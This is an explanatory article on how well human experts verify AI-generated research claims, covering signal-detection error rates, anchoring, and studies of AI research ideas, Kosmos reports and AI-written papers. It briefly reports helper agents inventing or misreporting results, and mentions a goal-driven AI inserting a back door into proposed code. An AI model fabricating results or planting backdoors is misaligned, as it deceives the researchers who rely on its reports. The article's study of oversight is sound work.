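# Human expert verification of AI-generated research claims: accuracy, anchoring and effort

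## What it means for an expert to verify an AI's claim

In expert verification of AI-generated research claims, a person who knows the field checks what an AI system has proposed, calculated or predicted before anyone relies on it. In AI safety, for example, a system might predict that a certain training method will make a language model less deceptive, meaning less likely to assert under pressure what it otherwise marks as false. The prediction comes with a page of reasons, some code and a few citations, and a researcher has an afternoon to decide whether to train the next model this way. Her approval is useful only if she would probably have withheld it had the prediction been wrong.

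She works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Deception is one of the failures the field tries to prevent, and AI systems already propose remedies for it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) set AI agents to work on ten alignment failures. Each agent picks a training method, writes it up, trains a small model for about half an hour and gets scores from a separate evaluator. Other researchers are working on the prediction half of the case, because AI agents can propose experiments faster than anyone can run them. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of real experiments to test whether language models can forecast the results of untried changes to training.

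The idea of asking an AI for such forecasts also comes from safety research. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that explains data and assigns probabilities to statements but has no goals and takes no actions. They suggest it could help people work out how to build more capable AI safely, or whether that is possible at all. They argue that it would deserve more trust than an agent with its own goals, which might insert a back door into the code it proposes. LawZero, the nonprofit developing the design, gives a weather example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. A user enters the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and the system returns a probability such as 0.05. A user could also enter a statement about a training method's effect on deception.

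A predictor with no hidden aims can still be wrong. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses "honest" to mean calibrated and non-strategic, and acknowledges that an honest predictor may err because it had too little data, a bad prior or too little computing power. The paper's safety argument does not cover harm from such mistakes. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls. Under the 2025 proposal, a reviewer could get some help by asking the system to justify each step of its explanation, but those justifications would come from the same system whose answer is in doubt.

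### Verification, appeal and plausibility

An expert verifies a claim by checking it against evidence that does not depend on the AI's own account of it. Cory-Wright argues more generally in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that a hypothesis has to survive tests against theory, data, experiment or formal reasoning, and that this separates discoveries from ideas that only appear plausible. In the deception case, the researcher could train a model with the method and run a test that the AI did not choose. She could also open a cited paper and check whether it reports what the AI says it does. Rereading the AI's explanation would not count as verification, however long she spent on it.

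Reviewers also record other judgments in the same way as verification. A reviewer may rate the idea's appeal, because it is new and elegant and she would like somebody to try it. She may prefer the proposal to a rival one, and that preference can be sound even when neither method works. Or she may follow the argument to its end and find no flaw in it.

Finding no flaw in an argument is especially hard to distinguish from verifying its claim, because in mathematics the two can be the same. A proof is the evidence for its theorem, so a person who checks every step has checked the claim. But even an excellent argument about what training will do to a neural network only gives a reason to expect that result. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) observes that many promising-looking AI research ideas fail when implemented. Before anyone runs the training, the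 researcher can verify parts of the case, such as whether the citation exists, the arithmetic is correct and the code does what the description says. These checks are worth doing, but the main claim remains a forecast.

### The claim, the checked object and the verdict

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, distinguish three things that the word "checked" conflates. The claim is what the author asserts. The checked object, which they call the artefact, is what somebody runs or reads, such as a script, a formal proof or a simulation. The verdict is the result, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". A good tool makes the step from object to verdict reliable, but it doesn't check whether the object represents the claim, so a verdict can be sound and still concern the wrong claim.

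In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a flawed proof of a true theorem, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof factors p as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. The Lean proof is valid, but anyone who treated it as a check of the written proof would wrongly conclude that the written proof was sound.

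In research, too, a formal proof can differ from the written argument it is meant to verify. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a gap in ChatGPT's written draft that its authors noticed when they already had a complete formal proof. The draft needed a function to be one-to-one, but it was not. Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic, had used a variant that worked instead, and the authors had to translate the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics to find out what Aristotle had done. In OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, the mismatch is in the statement itself. Bastounis and colleagues found a written estimate that needs four extra derivatives of a function where the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. They say only that the Lean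 code does not settle whether OpenAI's written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong.

Some claims are ambiguous until a person chooses a reading. Eigner and colleagues tested three tools on the statement that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x from 0 upwards, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.36788, so the statement is false if 0.37 is meant as an exact value and true if it is meant as a rounded one. Two of the tools refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while the third could not decide either. Only the author knows which reading was meant. Asking more AI systems does not resolve the ambiguity, since two systems that misread a sentence in the same way will agree.

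Their remedies are simple enough for a reviewer to use. The reviewer can write the claim down before running any tool, so that nobody can quietly swap it for an easier one, then translate the checked object back into plain language and compare it with the claim. The reviewer can also change one assumption and run the check again. If the claim depends on that assumption and the check still passes, the check never used it. They tried the tools on two short claims but did not run the full audit, so there is no measurement yet of how many mismatches the procedure catches or how long it takes.

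In alignment research, what a reviewer checks is further from what is claimed. The claim is that a method reduces deception, but the reviewer checks whether a small model's benchmark scores went up. Rerunning the benchmark and getting the same score verifies only the score. Chen and colleagues therefore test their results further. They keep one benchmark hidden from the agents, run open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and repeat the best method against deception on a model 4.5 times larger. Because the agents produce more methods than a person could rerun, a separate AI monitor compares each write-up with its code. The results held up under these tests, but the paper still limits one of its broader findings to the ten failures it measured. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why such substitutes are unavoidable.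 Nobody can safely put an advanced AI system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers must study proxies and then judge how much the proxies reveal, a "fuzzy" task without clear criteria for success.

### What an acceptance is worth

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem, in which a reviewer tries to detect wrong claims. Her miss rate is the share of wrong claims she accepts, and her false alarm rate is the share of correct claims she rejects. Terms vary between papers, and the same term can have opposite meanings. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the false alarm rate is the chance that a person accepts incorrect advice, which is a miss in the sense used above.

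Both rates enter into what an acceptance tells anyone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use here in odds, the chance that a claim is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong:

$$\text{odds after acceptance} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{1 - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{miss rate}}$$

The fraction is the rate at which the reviewer accepts correct claims divided by the rate at which she accepts wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, the fraction is 1 and her approval gives no information about whether a claim is correct.

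Suppose that 80% of an AI system's claims are correct, which makes the prior odds 4 to 1, and that the reviewer rejects 10% of correct claims. With a miss rate of 30%, the odds after acceptance are 4 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 12, or about 92%. With a miss rate of 80%, they are 4 × 0.9 / 0.8 = 4.5, or about 82%. These numbers are illustrative and come from no study. Counted out over 1,000 claims, they look like this:

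| Illustrative outcome per 1,000 claims | Miss rate 30% | Miss rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims accepted | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong claims accepted | 60 | 160 |
| Share of accepted claims that are correct | 92% | 82% |
| Correct claims rejected | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong claims rejected | 140 | 40 |
| Share of rejected claims that are correct | 36% | 67% |

The second reviewer's approval raises confidence in a claim by only two percentage points. Her rejections are not much use either, since two thirds of the claims she rejects are correct. She gives the right verdict on 760 of 1,000 claims, while someone who approved everything unread would get 800 right. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a reviewer when most claims are correct, and a study has to report accuracy on the incorrect claims separately.

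The chance that an accepted claim is correct depends as much on the share of correct claims in the batch as on the reviewer. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a count from Google DeepMind's attempt on the Erdős problems, a large collection of mathematical questions. Of 200 graded candidate solutions, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". If the better of the two imaginary reviewers checked such a batch, a claim she accepted would have about a 17% chance of being correct. To raise that chance to 90% with the same false alarm rate, she would have to miss fewer than 1% of the wrong claims.

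Reviewers miss more wrong claims when what they check doesn't match the claim. Suppose a reviewer finds every bug in the code but never asks whether the code tests the claim. If half of the wrong claims are wrong only because the code tests something else, she will miss at least half of the wrong claims, however skilled she is with code.

An overseer can also have a low miss rate because it readily rejects claims. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studied language models rather than people as overseers of AI recommendations, discusses a case in which the overseer misses 1% of errors and rejects 58% of correct recommendations. An acceptance from such an overseer is strong evidence, but in the 1,000 claims above it would reject 464 of the 800 correct ones. Signal detection theory distinguishes between the ability to tell correct claims from incorrect ones and a general readiness to reject claims,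 which is high in this overseer. A rejection may also be right by accident, so the same work records whether the overseer named the actual error.

### Why accuracy, anchoring and effort belong together

Even a well-measured pair of error rates depends on what the reviewer saw, in what order, and how long she had. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that people can detect a problem only if the relevant cues reach them in time, and that lapses in attention, motivation or training make them miss cues that do arrive. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors in a quiet experiment may catch far fewer at the end of a long queue of claims.

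What she sees first matters too. Anchoring is the pull of an answer already seen on a judgement that she should have formed from the evidence. Suppose the reviewer with the 30% miss rate checks only half of the claims properly and on the other half repeats the AI's answer. She now accepts every wrong claim in that second half, so her miss rate rises to 65%. Her false alarm rate falls to 5%, because repeating the AI never leads her to reject a correct claim. An acceptance from her lifts confidence from 80% to about 85%, where it used to lift it to 92%. Judged by her output she looks fine. She works faster, she agrees with the AI more often, and her overall accuracy slips only from 86% to 83%, a difference that a study of a few dozen claims could not detect. (These figures are illustrative as well.)

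To tell whether an AI's answer persuaded an expert or she already agreed with it, an experimenter has to know what she thought before she saw it. The experimenter can ask for a first estimate and record how far she then moves towards the AI's, a quantity called the weight of advice. *Beyond AI advice* counts acceptances only when the person's first decision differed from the AI's recommendation, so that prior agreement is not counted as persuasion. It also shows separately how often people accepted good advice and bad advice.

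Time is the easiest of the three to record and the easiest to misread. Thirty seconds spent on a long analysis is good evidence that nobody checked it, but a long session proves little by itself. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, specialists in language processing predicted which of two research ideas would work better in practice. Groups of five spent over 45 minutes in total on each prediction and were right 48.9% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. That is only about nine minutes per person, so we can't tell from this result whether such questions are beyond experts or whether these experts needed longer.

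## How well experts judge research ideas before anyone tests them

When an AI system proposes an idea that nobody has tried, a reviewer can only forecast whether it will work. Experts regularly make such forecasts when they review grant applications or choose what to work on next. A group at Stanford University tested how accurate these forecasts are by having experts rate written research ideas, then paying other experts to carry out some of the ideas.

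### Blind ratings of human and AI ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 natural language processing researchers to write one idea each. Every idea had to be a new way of prompting a language model, on one of seven topics that included coding, factual accuracy and safety. The writers had ten days and earned $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas.

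An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the competing ideas. It generated 4,000 short ideas for each topic, but only about 200 remained after it removed near-duplicates. It turned those into full proposals and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposals formed one AI group of 49. For another group of 49, the first author picked the best of the agent's proposals by hand, and 17 ideas were in both groups.

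Seventy-nine experts then reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from. All proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in a uniform style. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones after these changes were right half the time, no better than chance. Two to four people reviewed each idea, spending about 32 minutes per review, and gave it scores from 1 to 10.

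| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas, reranked by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. But the AI ideas were compared with ordinary expert ideas. Of the 49 expert writers, 37 thought of theirs on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on. In the paper's abstract, Si and colleagues describe the AI ideas as slightly weaker on feasibility, but that difference is not statistically significant.

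Reviewers agreed little about individual ideas, so an idea's score depended heavily on who reviewed it. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to identify the top and bottom quarter of all ideas, and checked how often the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The same measure was 66.0% in an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for submissions on language models to ICLR 2024, two large machine-learning conferences where reviewers read finished papers. An average over 49 ideas can still be meaningful, because individual disagreements partly cancel out.

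The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) and novelty (0.73). The correlation with feasibility was only 0.10, so a reviewer could doubt that a project was doable and still rate it highly.

### Looking for copied ideas

Novelty is the easiest of these scores to verify during review, because a reviewer can disprove it by finding an earlier paper with the same method. The Stanford reviewers linked to existing papers in 80 of their 298 reviews to argue that an idea was not new.

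Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to presume that each document copied earlier work and to search for the source. The experts examined 50 AI-written documents: 36 new proposals from a cheaper run of the Stanford agent, four AI proposals that the Stanford group had published as examples, and ten papers by another system, The AI Scientist. A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that a significant part of it came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both as plagiarism and asked the alleged sources' authors to confirm it.

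Those authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases, or 24%. Counting the cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach them raises the figure to 36%. Two of the four Stanford examples were among the confirmed cases. One of them, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matches a 2023 paper on measuring a language model's uncertainty part by part, under new names (a "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph"). The Stanford reviewers had not identified the source and had given this proposal an average overall score of 6, well above the AI average of 4.85.

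The 24% can't be treated as the miss rate of ordinary reviewers, because nobody gave the same 36 new proposals to a second group with the usual instructions. Gupta and Pruthi also included no human-written proposals, so their result does not show that AI systems copy more than people do. Experts who set out to find copying will also find some that isn't there. In four cases, the supposed source's authors lowered the expert's score by two points or more, though they may be quick to see their own work in somebody else's. Still, the Semantic Resonance case shows that qualified reviewers can miss a step-by-step match when the form's only question is how novel an idea is.

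Much of the difficulty lies in finding the source. Gupta and Pruthi had OpenAI's GPT-4o write disguised copies of known papers and tested whether software could detect them. Two language models recognised about 89% of the copies when given the original, but 51% and 69% when they had to search for it. Turnitin, a plagiarism service, detected none of the 36 copies it was given. A human reviewer who has never read the source also has to search for it, and half an hour per proposal leaves little time to do so.

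### The same ideas after execution

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested research ideas by having 43 researchers carry them out, 19 written by humans and 24 by AI. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning who had written it. They had three months to run the experiments, write a short paper and hand in their code, and they spent 103 hours on average (113 on a human idea and 94 on an AI one). Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind, with four or five reviewers per project.

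| Measure | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Correlation of before and after, human ideas | Correlation of before and after, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

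Reviewers scored the AI ideas above the human ideas on all four measures before anyone tested them, and below them on all four afterwards. The study establishes that the AI ideas' scores fell more on every measure, but not that the human ideas were better, because their later lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. Effectiveness matters most here, because reviewers were scoring a prediction before the test and a result after it. On that measure, the human ideas' score hardly changed, while the AI ideas' score fell by almost two points.

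The correlations measure whether the ideas that reviewers liked best within each group also turned out best. There is little sign that they did, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation is negative. But the groups are small. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Reviewers also disagreed so much about the same idea that they may have had some real foresight that these correlations don't detect.

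Comments from the two rounds help explain the drop. Before execution, reviewers often made their praise conditional on the experiments going well. One called a proposal "pretty hard to predict" and said it would merit acceptance at any conference if its experiments succeeded. After execution, nearly all reviewers discussed the results, and some found that a method did no better than a much simpler prompt. They also raised problems rarely mentioned before execution, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods, unusual metrics and high computing costs.

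Some of these problems could have been found without a hundred hours of work. The researcher who received one AI proposal found that it relied on a dataset of ethical dilemmas that does not exist. A reviewer could have checked that in minutes. She could also have seen from the experiment plan which earlier methods it left out, but she could only have guessed whether the proposed method would beat them.

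The early ratings therefore measured an idea's appeal better than its result. This is partly because reviewers gave an overall score, which can reasonably mean "worth having if it works", and a funder may want that judgement. But reviewers also rated how effective each method would be, and those ratings were too favourable to the AI ideas.

### Other explanations for the drop

Some of the drop is probably due to luck. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had initially averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the two full AI groups averaged 5.48 and 5.57. The 19 human ideas had initially averaged 4.83, below their full group's 5.10. Because the ratings are so noisy, new reviewers would tend to score both sets closer to their group averages even if nobody ran an experiment. If both gaps were entirely due to luck, they would account for roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference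 between the two drops, leaving more than half of it unexplained.

A harsher second panel is a less likely explanation, because it would have marked down the human ideas too, and it didn't do so on novelty, excitement or effectiveness. The researchers also changed the AI ideas only slightly more than the human ones, with an average of 3.1 changes per AI idea and 2.9 per human idea, all to details of the experiments. The most damaging kind of change affected six AI ideas that had called for evaluation by people, such as native speakers of several languages. The researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left those six ideas out, the difference between the drops in AI and human scores stayed almost the same.

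The researchers spent fewer hours on AI ideas, which could mean that they tried less hard or that the projects were simpler. Reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups and found the projects about equally faithful to the original proposals. Another worry is that 23 of the 66 people who started did not finish. According to Si and colleagues, only one of the 23 stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the rest had personal reasons.

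The final scores are still opinions, though reviewers read each project's results before scoring its effectiveness, and the form tied the scale to comparisons with established methods. A reviewer who found a paper dull might still have scored its results lower. A better test of foresight would use an outcome that doesn't depend on reviewers' judgment.

### Predicting which of two ideas works better

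In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked experts to pick the better of two research ideas without seeing the results. Both ideas had the same goal, such as getting past a model's safety training, and the better one was the idea that had won on more benchmarks in a published paper. Twenty-five experts took part, five on each of five topics, including alignment. About two thirds had published on their topic. Each expert chose an idea and wrote down a reason, and the majority vote of the five counted as the panel's prediction.

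The panels judged 22 of 45 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 48.9%, just below chance. With so few pairs, a true accuracy anywhere between about 35% and 63% would fit the result. Wen and colleagues also report 60.0% for the best expert on each topic, but they picked those experts by their scores on the same questions. If five people answered nine questions each by tossing coins, the best of them would average about 69%, so the 60.0% is no evidence that some of the experts were good at judging ideas.

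Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people voted at random. The random figure is above 50% because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Any judgement the experts shared did not help them pick the better idea. Mathematical complexity was one thing that misled them, as they often chose the more mathematical idea in pairs where it was the worse one.

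Models can be trained to make these predictions better than the experts did. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature. It got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right and 77% of a full set of 1,585. Without that training, leading models did about as badly as the experts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports that small models trained on past results match or beat leading models at such comparisons. The descriptions therefore contain useful information that the experts missed in nine minutes of reading.

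If two ideas start out equally likely to be the better one, an endorsement from a panel that performs at chance doesn't change the odds. Even a panel with 60% accuracy would only move them from 1:1 to 3:2 in favor of the idea it endorses.

Wen and colleagues also tested their trained system on ideas from the Stanford execution study, checking its predictions against the experimental results instead of reviewers' scores. It correctly predicted whether an idea would beat its baseline, the existing method it competed with, in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). This is weak evidence, because random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. They report no expert forecasts for the same cases.

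### Newer models and other fields

The Stanford ideas came from a 2024 model, and newer models may well produce better ones. That would raise the prior odds in the earlier formula that a proposal works. It would not by itself make an expert better at telling which proposals work, and her approval adds information only to the extent that she can tell. The figures for AI ideas are likely to go out of date faster than the evidence about reviewers.

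More recent blind comparisons test less. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared one-page plans for eight projects that researchers had thought up themselves. For each project, a researcher in the field and three AI systems each wrote a plan from the same title, background and goal. Four senior physicists, all co-authors of the study, scored the 32 plans blind. The human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51.

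This parity applies only to planning, because people supplied the idea in every project. The AI plans came from mid-2025 models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3), which are newer than the Stanford agent but well behind those of late 2026. Despite the blinding, reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, so their views about AI could have influenced the scores. They preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, but a weak human plan on gravitational waves, which scored 2.4 points, pulled the human average down.

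Liu and colleagues gave the same plans to two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5. Their scores for the human plans, 3.59 and 3.47, were close to the physicists' scores, but they gave the AI plans 4.47 and 4.41 and preferred them in all eight projects. This may be a pro-AI bias, as Liu and colleagues call it, but nobody carried out the plans, so the study cannot show whether the physicists or the models judged them more accurately. *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* (2026) describes another blind review, in which 12 researchers compared proposals from several AI methods with one another. That comparison does not show how the proposals would have ranked against human ones or whether they would have worked in the laboratory.

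It is unclear how far these results apply to alignment. Six of the 43 Stanford projects dealt with safety, too few to analyse separately, and all 43 were prompting methods that one person could test within three months. Whether a training method makes a model less deceptive depends on a longer chain of causes, so it should be harder to forecast. But a specialist who has seen several similar methods fail might forecast better than experts who spent half an hour on an unfamiliar idea.

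## How well experts check finished analyses, papers and proofs

Once an AI system has run an analysis or written a proof, a reviewer can repeat the calculation, look up the cited papers or follow the argument line by line, rather than forecast how the work will turn out. Most studies of such checks use the experts' verdicts to measure how often the AI is wrong, and provide much less evidence about the experts' own error rate.

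### Repeating an AI's analysis

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes three or four reports. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, so nobody will check all of it. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, sampled 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted.

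Every statement in a Kosmos report cites the code or paper behind it, but the experts did not see these sources. They analysed the data or searched the literature themselves, and marked a statement as refuted if they got a different result. Mitchener and colleagues give the results as percentages, and the counts below are the only ones that fit those percentages. The last column gives a 95% confidence range, which accounts for the small number of statements.

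| Kind of statement | Statements | Supported | Share supported | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

A synthesis statement interprets the results, often by combining an analysis with something from the literature. These did worse than the other two kinds, but there were only 19 of them, so it is hard to say by how much.

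Withholding the sources made the check more independent. Rerunning the AI's code would reproduce any mistakes in it, but an expert who writes her own analysis would have to make a matching mistake to get the same wrong number. Withholding the sources also made the test harsher, because two competent analysts can clean the same data differently and disagree, so an expert might refute a defensible statement. The check was not fully independent, because the experts knew what answer Kosmos had reached.

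The evaluators could at first answer "unsure". If they were unsure because a statement was unclear, Mitchener and colleagues clarified it or supplied more information, then asked for a firm verdict. A scientist reading a Kosmos report alone gets no such help, so the test may make the reports look slightly better than they are.

Edison Scientific ran the test on its own product, Kosmos, and chose the three reports, which it describes as representative. The paper calls the graders independent scientists, but it also credits several co-authors with evaluating Kosmos output and does not make clear whether they graded any of these statements.

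A bigger gap is that nobody measured the experts' own error rates. If $p$ is the share of statements that are really correct, the experts will mark this share as supported:

$$p \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate}) + (1 - p) \times \text{miss rate}$$

If the experts missed 30% of wrong statements and rejected 10% of correct ones, they would support 79.4% of the statements when about 82% were correct. If they missed 60% and rejected 5%, they would support the same share when only about 55% were correct. These error rates are invented, but the study doesn't rule out either pair. Having two experts grade each statement would at least have shown how often they disagreed.

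One of the paper's case studies helps explain why synthesis is difficult to check. Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice, and its estimates for the 15 most affected substances matched an earlier human analysis almost exactly. It then concluded that the brain cells were probably recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making more from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data cannot settle this, because the measurements recorded how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the cells were producing it. A reviewer could reproduce every number and still miss that the conclusion needed a different kind of data.

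Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims, so at an accuracy of 79.4%, about five would be wrong. An error in a background citation may do no harm, but a wrong interpretation can invalidate the discovery.

For two of the discoveries, Mitchener and colleagues also had a data-analysis agent test the claim on the original dataset. All five runs supported the claim in both cases. This is much weaker evidence than the experts' verdicts, because Kosmos relies on Edison's data-analysis agent, and the agent had been given the expected result. Mitchener and colleagues also tested both claims on data from other groups, which is a better check because a fluke in one dataset is unlikely to recur in another.

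### Comparing a finding with random genes

An expert can repeat an analysis correctly and confirm a pattern that arose by chance. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, checked for this problem in three hypotheses about radiation that Kosmos had drawn from public datasets. They rebuilt each analysis, then reran it thousands of times with randomly chosen genes in place of the ones Kosmos had named. If random genes often do as well, there is little reason to believe the hypothesis.

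The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-damage genes before radiation would respond more strongly afterwards. The data showed a weak relationship in the opposite direction, with a correlation of −0.40, and 75.6% of random gene sets gave a correlation at least that strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false, but the data only fail to support it. The dataset had just four usable cell lines, too few to refute the hypothesis. Ranking four points at random gives a correlation at least that strong 75% of the time, and even a perfect correlation would not have been statistically significant.

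The second hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, would predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. OGT did no better than an ordinary gene. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count this as the one well-supported discovery, although half of the hypothesis failed.

Even the CDO1 result needs another test. A rate of 0.39% means about 39 of the 10,000 random genes did as well as CDO1. If Kosmos picked CDO1 by searching all the genes for strong correlations, it was likely to find one this good. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos and that new data would be better.

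The third hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes could predict which prostate cancer patients would relapse after treatment. A score based on these genes correctly identified which of two patients relapsed sooner about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fewer than 2% of random gene sets did as well. But 37% of random sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients by at least as much, so Nusrat and Nusrat rated the result uncertain.

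Three hypotheses are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right, and "one in three" isn't comparable with the 79.4% above, because a hypothesis is a much more ambitious claim than a typical sentence in a report. The comparison with random genes is still useful because it tests something the 102-statement check mostly left out. An expert who recomputed the correlation for OGT would have found it and might have marked the statement as supported.

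### Papers graded by people who had studied the same question

Whole research papers are harder to grade than single statements, and experts often disagree about them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that when the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments, but not to verify every line.

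Developers have submitted AI-written papers to this kind of review, and one of three papers by The AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. Kirgis and colleagues warn that such acceptances are weak evidence on their own, because a developer can generate many papers cheaply, submit them all and announce only those accepted.

One study used a different method, called a shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an AI agent the central question from each of two papers that nobody outside the teams that wrote them had seen yet, and had the original authors grade what the agent wrote. The agent could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the questions.

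One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it usually handles. The original authors worded the questions without hinting at a promising approach. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web.

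The two graders rejected both papers and were confident in their scores. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1. The graders found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify and the writing very hard to follow. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, thought its results came from choices made after the fact. Viet Nguyen called the detector paper's argument a "proof by example" because the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

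Parts of the work impressed the researchers. The agents reviewed the literature well, ran hundreds of hours of computing without trouble, and started from hypotheses much like those the researchers had first considered. The personas agent also made a small finding relevant to alignment. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

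The team used the logs to help explain how good hypotheses turned into poor papers. It spent over a hundred hours on them, according to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by two of the study's leaders. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, using small or artificial datasets, and never went back to look for a new approach even though it had 110 hours left. Both agents used less than half of their model budget. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS could have rejected them without a review.

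Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the lead agent caught it each time. A reviewer looking only for fabrication would therefore have found nothing wrong. The papers failed because of the experiments the agents chose and the conclusions they drew, and these faults are harder to find by checking a paper's numbers.

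The agents also had AI review their drafts, and these reviews found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. But the reviews listed the most damaging faults among many minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave too much weight to its recommendation. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues note that this does not prove it could recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

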